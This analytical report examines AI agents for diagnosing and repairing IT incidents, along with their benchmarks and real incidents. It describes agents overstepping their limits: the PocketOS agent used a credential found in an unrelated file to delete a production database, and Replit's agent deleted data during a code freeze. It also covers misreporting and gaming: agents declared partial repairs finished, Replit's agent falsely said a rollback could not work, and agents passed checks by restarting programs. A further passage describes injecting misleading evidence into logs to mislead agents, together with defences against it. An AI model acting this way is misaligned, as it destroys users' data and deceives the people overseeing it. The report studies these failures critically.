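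Google could also give engineers a random share of the minor incidents that its agents would normally handle. This would keep engineers in practice and let Google compare their speed and error rate with the agents'. Some customers would wait longer for a repair, so the share would have to be small and exclude anything urgent.

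## Agents that watch systems and diagnose faults

A company that can't build agents like Google's can buy one from the firm that already hosts or monitors its systems. Datadog, which makes monitoring software, sells Bits AI SRE. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells AWS DevOps Agent, and Microsoft sells Azure SRE Agent. All three can start investigating when an alert fires, ideally finishing before the on-call engineer starts work, and can now also repair some faults. But in the most demanding recent test of repairs, the best model failed more than a third of the time.

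### What the products can read and change

The table summarises the vendors' own documentation. Kubernetes, which appears in it, is software that many companies use to run programs across groups of machines.

| Product | Reads | Can change | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datadog Bits AI SRE | Metrics, logs, request traces, recent changes, runbooks, source code | Programs on Kubernetes; AWS resources, in preview | No infrastructure changes until an administrator permits specific actions |
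| AWS DevOps Agent | Metrics, logs, resource settings, deployments, source code | AWS resources, from a fixed list of actions; tools such as GitHub | Changes switched off; once on, each needs approval |
| Azure SRE Agent | Metrics, logs, deployments, configuration changes | Azure resources that the customer lets it modify | Read-only; with write permission, it proposes changes and waits |

Datadog has widened its agent's authority in stages. The agent in Tai's *Introducing Bits AI SRE, your AI on-call teammate* investigated alerts, while code fixes and one-click messages to colleagues were still in preview. Datadog's *DASH 2026* (2026) then announced a preview in which the agent could restart programs and run repair scripts. According to Datadog's *Bits Remediation*, an engineer can now copy a suggested command, approve it with one click or, in a preview, let the agent act alone. The agent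 can carry out an action itself only if the action is covered by a guardrail, a rule stating which actions the agent may take on which resources.

AWS originally advised customers to give its agent only read permissions, then added the ability to make changes on 25 August 2026. Takayama (2026) tested this ability in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*. AWS's ready-made policy, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*, sets the agent's maximum permissions, which cover almost everything except managing accounts, identities and credentials. When an engineer approves a change, however, the agent gets temporary credentials for that operation alone, and only if AWS's list of supported actions includes it. The agent will not delete resources even with approval.

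In Takayama's first test, the agent planned to restore a deleted firewall rule but could not, because that action was not on AWS's list. In the second, Takayama approved the repair of a network route, and the agent restored the connection. By November, AWS's *Document history* listed guidance for actions in outside tools, including GitHub and PagerDuty.

Microsoft's agent also cannot delete resources or modify any that the customer has locked as read-only. Microsoft recommends the broadest option, write access to a whole subscription, only for development and testing. According to Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions*, only administrators can approve the agent's proposals. If the agent lacks a permission it needs, it can request temporary use of a user's own access, so the limits also depend on how carefully users answer these requests.

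AWS requires approval for every change, while Microsoft lets customers drop that step for chosen kinds of work, as does Datadog in its preview. Datadog's agent suggests dropping it after a team has approved the same kind of fix several times, according to Hsiao, Kalish and Vaidyanathan in *Remediate issues autonomously with Bits Infrastructure Operations*. Microsoft gives similar advice, but in both cases the approvals don't show that the fixes worked.

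### Separating cause from symptom

Suppose an online shop has a stock service, which checkout and search both use to look up items in a database. At 14:00 a configuration change lowers the limit on database connections from 40 to 10 for each of the service's servers. A request holds a connection for 50 milliseconds, so ten connections can handle 200 requests a second. Each server receives 300, so its queue grows by 100 requests a second. After four seconds the queue holds 400 requests, and a new request has to wait two seconds, the point at which checkout and search time out.

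Alerts fire for checkout, search and the home page. The stock service may raise none, because it still answers requests, only too late. There is also a false lead, since checkout's developers released a new version at 13:55. An agent has four kinds of evidence to work with:

- Metrics, which are measurements over time, show that the stock service slowed down just before the other services began to fail. It is receiving no more requests than before, so the new version of checkout isn't overloading it. The database is less busy than usual.
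- Logs, the messages that programs write as they run, contain thousands of timeout errors from checkout. That number mostly reflects how many customers are trying to pay. A few messages from the stock service mention waiting for a connection.
- Traces record how long a single request spends in each service. Failed requests from both checkout and search spend nearly all their time in the stock service, before the database query begins.
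- The change history lists the release and the configuration change. The release does not explain why search is failing too, whereas the lower connection limit explains everything above.

The agent could test this diagnosis by restoring the limit on one server. If that server recovers while the others stay slow, the limit is very probably the cause.

Other actions would also silence the alerts. Doubling the number of servers, for example, would reduce the load on each to 150 requests a second, below its capacity of 200. The errors would stop, but the wrong setting would remain and the shop would pay for twice as many servers.

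Commercial agents diagnose faults in different ways. Datadog's agent generates several hypotheses and marks each as validated, invalidated or inconclusive. In SE Radio's *Birol Yildiz on Building an Agentic AI SRE*, the chief executive of iLert, a German company, explains that before anything goes wrong, its agent learns which services depend on one another. The agent can then recognise that alerts from two services may have one cause.

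### Naming the right cause

Independent tests mostly use research or coding agents, so they are only indirect evidence about the commercial products. OpenRCA (2025) tests only diagnosis. In each of its 335 cases, the model must search a large body of recorded logs, metrics and traces for the cause of a failure. OpenRCA's own agent wrote and ran programs to search the data, an approach that *EviRCA* (2026) found costly and unstable.

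Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026) applies a similar test to current models, using 59 recorded Kubernetes incidents based on IBM's ITBench. A model scores zero if it misses any cause. If it finds them all, its score is the share of its answers that are correct. An agent that named the faulty setting in the shop along with three affected services would score 25 per cent.

Claude Opus 4.7 led the first results of Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* in May 2026 with 47 per cent. On the newer leaderboard, GPT-5.6 Sol leads with 56.2 per cent, followed by Step 5 Preview with 55.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5. The benchmark has only 59 incidents, so each score has a margin of error of up to about 13 points, which is too large to rank the top three reliably.

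Longer investigations did not reliably produce better answers. In May, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took an average of 83 turns and scored 30 per cent, while GPT-5.5 took 31 turns and scored 46 per cent. Models that kept searching tended to add symptoms to their lists of causes.

### Right answers without sound evidence

An agent that always blamed the latest change would have been right about the shop without reading any traces, but it would be wrong whenever the latest change was harmless. OpenRCA graded only the final answer, so a lucky guess scored the same as a sound diagnosis. OpenRCA 2.0 also checks the steps from cause to symptom, and *DataTrace* (2026) reports that a large share of correct answers were not supported by such steps.

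*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) reports that in another test, Cloud-OpsBench, the right cause was found in 76 per cent of cases, but a complete set of evidence in only 38 per cent. If both figures cover the same cases, at least half of the correct answers lacked complete evidence. Grading answers by their similarity to a reference answer can also hide a partly wrong diagnosis, as *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) points out.

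Evidence matters to engineers as well as researchers. An engineer can check a report in a minute if it includes the relevant trace, but has to repeat the investigation if it only names a cause.

### Repairing a live system

AIOpsLab and the original ITBench, two tests from 2025, let agents change running systems, but their checks were easy to satisfy. AIOpsLab passed a repair if every service was running afterwards, and ITBench passed it if the alert cleared. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent could pass 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems by repeatedly restarting programs. The early scores are now mainly of historical interest. When Clark and colleagues moved 34 problems from the two tests into their own test, SREGym, the best agent repaired 83 per cent of them.

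SREGym has 90 problems and checks separately whether the agent found the cause and whether the system recovered. It can also add noise, meaning brief, harmless disturbances unrelated to the fault. Without noise, the coding agent Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, correctly diagnosed 72.6 per cent of problems and repaired 75.6 per cent, but did both for only 60.7 per cent. About one in five of its successful repairs therefore followed a wrong diagnosis. Some agents recognised a familiar symptom and applied the usual remedy, while others noticed that the fault persisted and tried something else.

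Noise lowered Claude Code's rate of correct diagnosis to 62.6 per cent but barely changed its repair rate. Agents tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly, and some found evidence of the real cause but dismissed it because it did not fit their explanation. They also struggled with faults below the application level. When a disk intermittently returned errors, the agents did not propose checking it in any of the runs that Clark and colleagues examined.

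In October, Fu and colleagues tested newer models on a stricter benchmark, Incident-Arena, which gives an agent an hour to repair one of 20 faults in a running application. To pass, the service must stay healthy under continuing traffic, the repair must survive a restart or a repeat of the fault's trigger, and the agent must not have changed anything outside its permitted scope. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 64.3 per cent of trials at its best setting and 59 per cent across all settings. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 54 per cent.

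Agents often found the fix quickly but still failed. They took their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes. They carried out every step of the reference solution in 55 per cent of trials, but 41 per cent of those trials failed. In about half of these failures, the agent stopped while the service was still impaired, sometimes by a backlog or damaged records. In most of the rest, it broke a safety rule, for instance by setting a limit correctly and then raising it too far.

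In 595 trials with several faults, agents completed only part of the repair, but they declared it finished in 549 of them. Among models with five reasoning settings, the highest setting raised the pass rate only from 39.2 to 43.8 per cent, a difference that could be chance, and multiplied the cost by 2.3.

The 20 tasks, 13 of them in one application, can't show how often agents would succeed elsewhere. Fu and colleagues did not test people, but they cite DBA-Bench, where human database administrators safely repaired 93.4 per cent of faults and the best automated system repaired 17.9 per cent. They also cite R2Act, where 39.5 to 62.0 per cent of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid repair. So a vendor's figure for correct diagnoses is a poor guide to whether its agent should act alone.

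### Errors that reach the engineer

Datadog has described two mistakes by early versions of its agent. In one, a messaging system had fallen behind because it was slow to record its progress. One of the agent's 12 queries found this, but another returned alarming errors from a different service, and the agent blamed those in its final report. Shan and Ratchford explain in *How we built an AI SRE agent that investigates like a team* that the agent had summarised everything at once. The newer version examines only data relevant to the hypothesis it is testing.

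In the other incident, the agent correctly reported that a program had crashed because it ran out of memory, but it stopped investigating before finding that unusually large messages had filled the memory. Missing the underlying cause matters more once agents make repairs. Hsiao and colleagues use raising memory limits as their example of a fix that a team might approve repeatedly and then automate. If oversized messages are the real cause, a higher limit may only delay the next crash.

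Engineers who use such tools say the main benefit is having less to read. In InfoQ's *AI-Powered SRE for Autonomous Incident Response*, Rohit Dhawan, an engineering manager at Amazon, describes support tickets that arrive with 40 or 50 comments. He estimates that summaries save at least 15 to 20 minutes. Pavan Madduri of Grainger, an industrial supplier, has agents compare logs with scaling data and draft a correction for the on-call engineer to review after waking up.

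Alina Astapovich of Storytel, an audiobook company, is more wary, because an agent may blame a group of machines that the company shut down three years ago if old documentation still mentions it. She advises reviewing every suggestion before acting, even at 3 a.m., though engineers are most likely to accept a fluent, confident report at that hour. Goutham Rao, whose company NeuBird sells such agents, warns that engineers stop trusting an AI that misdirects them during an outage.

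A fairly inaccurate agent can still save time if it only gives advice. Suppose an engineer needs 30 minutes to diagnose a fault alone and 5 minutes to confirm a correct report. If 60 per cent of reports are correct, the correct ones save an average of 15 minutes per incident. Wrong reports would have to waste an average of 37.5 minutes each to cancel that out. The calculation doesn't apply to an agent that acts on its diagnosis, because a wrong repair can cause a new outage.

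Vendors publish little of the data a customer would need for this calculation. Shan and Ratchford claim that Datadog's agent reduces the time to resolve incidents by "up to 95%", but they give only this best case, with no average or error rate. Yildiz is more candid about iLert's agent, which aims to finish a diagnosis within four minutes but sometimes takes ten. The company can't measure the agent's accuracy precisely because users rarely rate the results.

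### Logs that outsiders can write

Attackers can plant misleading evidence in logs, which often contain text from outsiders, such as the address a visitor requested or the name the visitor's software reports for itself. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) therefore argues that a system that passes logs to a language model should treat them as untrusted. In 2025, researchers sent requests that left misleading records in a system's telemetry (its logs, metrics and traces). Agents that read those records then compromised the systems they were supposed to look after, according to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026).

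This is a form of prompt injection, but the planted text can look like ordinary evidence for a false cause instead of an instruction, making a harmful repair seem reasonable. An engineer's approval is then a weaker safeguard, because the engineer may be relying on the same false evidence.

One defence uses the telemetry's known structure to clean the parts that outsiders could have written, before the model reads any of it. In the experiments, this blocked the attacks without reducing the agents' normal performance. Cleaning would probably do little harm in a case like the shop's, where the diagnosis depends on timings and settings. It could do more harm when unusual customer input caused the fault, because it might remove the evidence.

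Filters are unlikely to stop every attack. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested four defences for AI systems that analyse security logs, and some attacks succeeded against all of them. The tests used GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, so the success rates may not apply to current agents. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) identifies tickets, runbooks and chat transcripts as other possible routes for attacks. Datadog is previewing a feature that saves lessons from runbooks, chats and past investigations for later use, so a planted falsehood could outlast the incident in which it first appeared.

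As at Google, limits on an agent's actions still help when the false evidence misleads it. With AWS's temporary credentials, a misled agent could carry out only the operation an engineer had approved. An agent acting alone with write access to a whole Azure subscription could do far more damage, even if it couldn't delete anything.

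## Agents that deleted live systems: AWS Cost Explorer and PocketOS

AWS DevOps Agent and Azure SRE Agent cannot delete a customer's resources. Two coding agents without that limit caused the best-known deletions of live systems. In December 2025 Kiro, an agent that Amazon sells and also uses itself, reportedly deleted part of a live AWS system and took down a cost-reporting service for 13 hours. In April 2026 an agent running a Claude model deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company, in about nine seconds. Amazon says that its incident was a human error and that AI's involvement was a coincidence, but the details of both cases suggest that this explanation is only partly right.

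### Cost Explorer, December 2025

AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, failed in one of the two AWS regions in mainland China in mid-December. The AI Incident Database could not establish a more exact date (*Incident 1442*, 2026). Two months later, Rosner-Uddin (2026) reported the cause in the Financial Times article *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*, citing four people familiar with the matter.

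These people said that engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes, and that it decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". An environment is presumably the set of servers, settings and storage that one copy of a service runs on. Engineers often delete and rebuild test environments, because nobody depends on them. Doing the same to a live environment causes an outage that lasts until the new one works. Neither Rosner-Uddin nor Amazon explains what problem Kiro was trying to solve, exactly what it deleted or why recovery took so long.

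Kiro could delete the environment because it worked with an engineer's permissions. Employees told Rosner-Uddin that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them. Amazon replied that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro requests authorisation before every action by default. This doesn't explain why the authorisation request failed to stop the deletion. Either the engineer approved it, or someone had turned the requests off. A senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests the requests were off.

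Amazon published a rebuttal the day after the report, but it contradicts less of the story than its tone suggests.

| Point | Financial Times sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Kiro chose to delete and recreate an environment | A misconfigured role; does not deny that Kiro made the change |
| Duration | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| Extent | One system that customers use | One service in one of 39 regions, and no customer enquiries |
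| Second person's approval | Missing, though normally required | Made peer review mandatory for production access afterwards |
| Earlier incident with another AI tool | A production outage | Says the claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false" |

The new peer-review rule supports the employees' account. If a second person's approval was already normal practice, making it mandatory suggests that it had been optional.

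The last row concerns Amazon Q Developer, an older AI coding assistant. Three employees said it was involved in a disruption before the Kiro one. Amazon first told the Financial Times that user error was the cause "in both instances", and that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". A day later it denied that a second event had affected AWS at all. Both statements could be true if the disruption hit only an internal system. Nobody has published what the tool did, so the incident adds little to the evidence about agents.

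### The rule changes reported in March 2026

Three weeks later a dispute began over outages on Amazon's shopping website, where customers had been unable to check out or see prices for nearly six hours. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted an internal briefing note describing a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listing "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, the newspaper saw two versions of the note, and the later one omitted the reference to AI.

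The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change. NDTV, citing Business Insider, described a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical retail systems, during which engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before releasing it.

Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools, and said the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims. The denial is consistent with the 90-day reset if the two reviews applied to every change, whether or not the engineer used AI to write it. But it contradicts the sign-off rule, which the newspaper attributed to the briefing note.

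Amazon accepted that one of the retail outages involved an AI tool. An engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still described the cause as "unrelated to AI", arguing that its systems had let one engineer's error spread too far. That description is overstated because the tool passed on the outdated information as advice, although the engineer might have made the same mistake after reading the wiki directly. The incident also illustrates the risk of old documentation that Astapovich described at Storytel, and the tool contributed to the outage without needing permission to change anything.

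Amazon has also said it has no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* notes that the company provided no data with which outsiders could check this. A list of AI-related outages can't settle the question either, because AI may be involved in a large share of all changes. Amazon wanted 80 per cent of its developers to use AI for coding every week. If, say, 60 per cent of changes involve AI and are just as risky as the rest, about 60 per cent of outages will involve AI too. A more useful figure would be outages per thousand changes, with and without AI, which Amazon is well placed to calculate.

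### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The two best sources on its lost database are accounts by the companies involved. PocketOS's founder published one about 30 hours after the deletion (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). Railway, which hosted the database, responded a few days later (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Both had reason to blame someone else, but their accounts agree on most of the events.

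On Friday 24 April, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of its product, when it found that some credentials did not match. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, which is a virtual disk on Railway's servers, instead of stopping to report the problem.

To do that it needed an API token, a secret string that a program sends to prove it is allowed to give Railway instructions. The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent a single request containing the token, the delete instruction and the volume's ID. Railway deleted the volume, which held the production database, immediately and without asking for confirmation.

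### Which credential the agent used

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains with Railway's command-line tool, and did not know it could also delete data. Abdelwahab confirms the token had "account scoped" access, the broadest kind, which covers everything in a customer's account.

Some secondary reports differ from the first-hand accounts. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* describes PocketOS as using the agent on live infrastructure instead of keeping it in a test environment, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation writes that the developer gave the model access to production. According to both first-hand accounts, nobody had assigned the agent work in production. It reached the live database because a working key was stored where the agent could read it.

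Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", with full access that can't be restricted. Abdelwahab replies that customers can limit a token to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, but concedes that Railway's set-up process did not make the choice obvious.

Railway is right that narrower tokens existed, but one probably would not have saved the database. Crane used the token to manage domains for PocketOS's services. If those included the live product, even a token limited to one project would have needed access to production. The token types that Abdelwahab lists differ in where they work, and only the separate system for outside apps is described as having more detailed permissions. Crane needed a token that could change domains but not delete volumes, and Railway does not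 appear to have offered one for this purpose.

### Why the backups went too, and what came back

Crane reported that the deletion also removed the backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume as the data. Railway warned in its documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". PocketOS restored the newest copy it could find, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived at its customers' businesses to collect cars whose bookings no longer existed. Crane spent the day helping those customers rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and e-mails.

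Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, in case it loses a data centre. The delete instruction had spread to the backup records, so backups looked unavailable on the customer's screen. Abdelwahab writes that Railway has since recovered the database with all the customer's data. Tom's Hardware also reports the recovery.

The recovery explains the main conflict between later accounts. Crane's post describes three months of missing data because it predates the recovery. The OECD's AI-generated summary of 27 April, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), reports "significant data loss" and a 30-hour outage. The 30 hours seem to be a misreading of how much time had passed when Crane wrote. PocketOS's customers were working again by then, with gaps in their records. The lasting harm was probably a few days of disruption and emergency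 work.

Railway may not be able to rescue other customers in the same way. On its forum, a customer who had accidentally deleted the contents of a production database pointed to the PocketOS recovery and asked for similar help. The customer had already been told that Railway could do nothing without backups the customer had made or switched on, according to a reply quoted in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* (docrocket-mad).

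Railway's most useful change was to delay deletion. Customers who deleted a volume through its website already had 48 hours to change their minds. Deletions through the API, which agents were likely to use, had no such delay because customers' scripts had long relied on Railway carrying out instructions immediately. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both routes and also delays the deletion of backups. These delays would have saved PocketOS's data regardless of what the token allowed or what the agent was trying to do.

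Crane also blames Cursor, which advertises guardrails that can stop an agent from destroying production systems. PocketOS had also given the agent written safety rules of its own, but like the sliders in DX Terminal Pro, these were only advice. Crane argues that the token system and the API should enforce the limits instead, and Railway's changes are partly in line with that.

### Three cases with thinner evidence

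In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, a company that lets people build software by describing it, deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the system. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reports that the agent called this "a catastrophic failure on my part" and that Replit's chief executive responded to the deletion. The customer, the investor Jason Lemkin, described the episode publicly as it happened. The event is therefore fairly well established, although most of the detail comes from Lemkin and the agent's messages. Replit said afterwards that it would separate development databases from production databases.

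The next case is much less well documented. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* relies on a post by one Reddit user and two write-ups, which disagree about whether the incident happened in late July or early August 2026. The user had given Claude Opus 5 access to the live database of a personal project and asked it to repair the database's structure. The agent used Prisma, a tool that can compare two versions of a database's structure using a disposable "shadow" database, which it empties. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address as the shadow, and Prisma deleted all 22 tables. The user later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

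This account is technically plausible, since giving Prisma the wrong address would have that effect. But nobody appears to have confirmed it independently, and the only witness is an anonymous user.

The Swedish television case may not have involved an agent. On 14 October 2026 the newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to a server and that the agent had deleted the whole edited season of *The Challenge Sverige*. Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, repeated the claim in a headline that day. By then the broadcaster, TV4, had confirmed only a "technical breakdown" and said it did not know of any AI involvement.

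TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said that no AI agent had acted independently and blamed the "human factor" and a failed backup. Landymore (2026) pointed out in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* that this did not fully rule out AI, since a person might have been using an AI tool. Five days after the first report, Priestley (2026) reported in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that TV4's investigation had found human error and no AI involvement. The raw footage survives, and the editors are recutting the season for 2027.

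TV4 is not a neutral party, but a named executive and an internal investigation are better evidence than unnamed sources. The case should not count as an agent failure unless new evidence emerges. It does show how readily people now believe such stories, which matters when counting incidents from headlines.

### Human error or AI error?

Amazon mainly argues that the same thing "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". This is true in the sense that AWS would have executed a delete command from anyone with that engineer's permissions, just as Railway would have executed one from anyone with Crane's token. Abdelwahab makes the same point, writing that Railway's API treated the agent's request like any other.

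But this shows only that another tool could have deleted the system, not that it would have. A fairer test is to ask whether an ordinary script with the same task and permissions would have deleted it, and separately whether narrower permissions would have prevented the loss.

| Incident | Would a script have deleted the data? | Would narrower permissions have prevented it? | Quality of evidence |
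|---|---|---|---|
| Cost Explorer | Probably not, unless someone had written that step into it | Probably | Four unnamed sources; Amazon confirms the outage but disputes the cause |
| PocketOS | No | Yes, if they had excluded deletion | Good; the customer and the host agree on the main events |
| Replit | Probably not | Yes | Fair; a named customer and a response from the company |
| Claude Opus 5 | Only if its author had made the same mistake | Yes | Weak; one anonymous user |
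| Swedish television | Unknown | Unknown, though a working backup would have | Poor; the broadcaster found no AI involvement |

PocketOS is the clearest case of an error that required both the permissions and the model's choices, so it makes little sense to attribute it to only one. Crane's permissions allowed the deletion, but a script written for a staging task would have reported an error and stopped when it met the mismatched credentials. It would not have searched unrelated files for another key or chosen deletion as a fix.

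The Cost Explorer case is probably similar to PocketOS, but the evidence is weaker because nobody has published the engineers' instructions to Kiro. If an engineer told Kiro to rebuild the environment, or read its plan and approved it, Amazon's description is fair. If the engineers only asked Kiro to resolve a fault, the model itself decided to delete the environment. Rosner-Uddin's sources support the second version.

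The Claude Opus 5 case comes closest to Amazon's description. The agent was trying to do what its user had asked, with the access the user had given it, but put a wrong address in a command. Tired programmers also make this kind of mistake, and the result would have been the same.

Ordinary automation can cause worse damage than any of these agents did. In October 2025, AWS had a 15-hour outage that took many companies' apps, including ChatGPT, offline. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software. In 2024, Google Cloud deleted the systems of an Australian pension fund with $124 billion in assets. The fund would have lost all the data it kept there if it had not also stored a backup with another company, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024).

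After a script fails, engineers can find and correct the faulty line, and the script will not fail that way again. An agent has no such line. Crane could delete that one token, but another agent might find a different secret in another file.

This makes permissions more important, so Amazon is right about much of the fix, even though its explanation of the cause is incomplete. Removing the power to delete protects against mistakes by a person, a script or a model. So does a backup that the person or program making the mistake can't reach. The Australian fund had such a backup, and the Swedish producers apparently did not.

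PocketOS's agent, however, went beyond the access anyone had meant it to have. Giving an agent its own restricted identity, as Google does, won't help much if the agent can take a more powerful one from a file. Companies therefore also need to keep other credentials off the machines where agents work.

Requiring a second person's approval might have stopped Kiro, but reviewers need time to read what they approve. Last Week in AWS, a commentary site, remarked that Amazon's reviews relied on the kind of staff it had been laying off by the thousands. Reviewers also approve a plan most easily when it sounds routine, as deleting and recreating an environment does to someone who believes it is a test environment.

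Calling these incidents human error can make sense as a statement about responsibility, because Amazon's engineers chose to use Kiro and Amazon decided what they could do with it. A company should answer for its agent's actions whether or not a person made the error. But treating human error as the cause can lead a company to retrain one engineer without examining the agent's behaviour.

### Why an agent's apology is weak evidence

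After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain itself, and it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane presented this reply as the agent "on the record, in writing", and it became the most quoted part of the story. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised treating some details with caution because they came from the chatbot.

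The caution is justified because a model explaining an earlier action works from the record the harness feeds back to it. Unless that record includes the model's earlier reasoning, the model is in much the same position as an outsider reading the log.

The question also affects the answer, because models often agree with a user who accuses them of something, and a full apology is the natural reply to an angry customer who has just lost a database. The PocketOS agent seems to have admitted to more than it needed to. It cited a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" without being asked. The deletion went against the spirit of that rule but not its wording, since the agent had not used Git, a program that tracks versions of code, to delete the volume.

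Railway's account supports the agent's statements in its reply that it sent the delete request and that nobody had asked for the deletion. The agent also gave a reason, saying it had guessed about staging, but Crane's post contains no reasoning from before the deletion that could support this claim.

At least three explanations would fit the apology. The model may have believed that the volume belonged to staging. It may never have considered which environment the volume was in. Or it may have recognised some risk and gone ahead to finish the task. Clearer labels on production volumes would help in the first case and perhaps in the second, but might make no difference in the third.

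An agent can also give wrong information after a failure. Lemkin said that Replit's agent told him a rollback could not restore the database, but that it worked when he tried it. A customer who trusted the agent might have given up on recoverable data.

Repeating the situation would provide much better evidence than asking the agent. Cursor or Anthropic could rebuild PocketOS's staging environment with harmless data, leave a similar token in an unrelated file and run the same task several hundred times, labeling the volume as production in half of the runs. If the label sharply reduced deletions, a mistaken belief about staging would be a good explanation. If it didn't, the reason given in the apology was probably wrong.

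## How much authority agents have, and how often they fail

The PocketOS deletion shows what an agent can do with too much access, but estimating how common such errors are requires data from many deployments. The best such data describe how closely people supervise agents. Much less is known about how often agents take a wrong action, because almost nobody publishes both the number of errors and the number of actions.

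### How far agents run alone

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 306 people who build agents and interviews with 20 teams. The main survey results cover the 86 respondents whose systems were in use or in a pilot. The most common fields were technology (48 per cent) and finance and banking (44 per cent), and respondents could name more than one.

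Of the 60 respondents who answered the question, 68 per cent said their agent took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47 per cent said fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One team's reliability agent could only read data and write bug reports, and another team's agent recommended actions that engineers then carried out. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent ran in an isolated environment, with checks before any change reached the live system.

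With 60 answers, the 68 per cent figure has a margin of error of about 12 points. The sample is a bigger problem because many respondents came from the researchers' own networks and events. Pan and colleagues advise against treating their numbers as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The study also ended in November 2025, before Robinhood accepted outside agents and AWS let its agent make changes.

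Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the company's API, the interface that customers' software uses to reach Claude. Anthropic used Claude to classify each call. Nearly half belonged to software engineering, while finance, customer service and other fields each made up no more than a few per cent.

Finance looks much smaller in Anthropic's data than in the survey, partly because the survey counted each system once, however rarely it ran, while Anthropic counted every call. A coding agent that edited a file 200 times therefore counted 200 times. Neither study measured how many agents can move money or change a live system without approval.

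Anthropic found that 80 per cent of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73 per cent seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared irreversible. Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand and found that they sometimes recorded a person's involvement where there was none but rarely missed it where there was, so the 73 per cent is probably too high. But some customers may review an agent's work later, in systems that Anthropic can't see.

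The low share of irreversible calls is reassuring about the average call but is a poor guide to trading, where nearly every executed order is final. Claude also rated each call from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk, and Anthropic averaged the ratings over groups of similar calls. Three of the groups Anthropic lists are close to the work of trading, monitoring and server agents.

| Kind of call | Average autonomy | Average risk |
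|---|---|---|
| Automated checks of a system's health | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Cryptocurrency trades for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |

The trading agents were among the most autonomous in the sample. Their risk rating seems low, but Claude rated each call separately, and Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real. The median account in DX Terminal Pro lost half its stake over three weeks, often through trades that would each have looked harmless.

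### Approval habits

Anthropic could follow whole sessions only in Claude Code, its coding agent, which by default asks users to approve each action. New users turned on full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026 found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, so many could reach 750 sessions quickly.

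Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they had switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, though experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The figures come from people who were present while the agent worked, so they may not apply to agents left unattended, such as a trading agent that runs overnight.

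Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Missing credentials or access was a common reason, accounting for about 12 per cent of these stops. The PocketOS agent faced a similar problem but did not stop. It is useful for an agent to stop and ask, but a company can't rely on this the way it can rely on withholding permissions.

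Anthropic argues that rules should not require a person to approve every action, because this causes friction without necessarily making agents safer. The argument is fairly strong for software, since a developer can test the code and discard it before release. Anthropic notes that supervising without approving each action may work less well where checking the output takes as much expertise as producing it. It also works badly for actions that take effect immediately and can't be undone. No one can stop a blockchain trade once it has settled, so approval or a limit in code has to come first.

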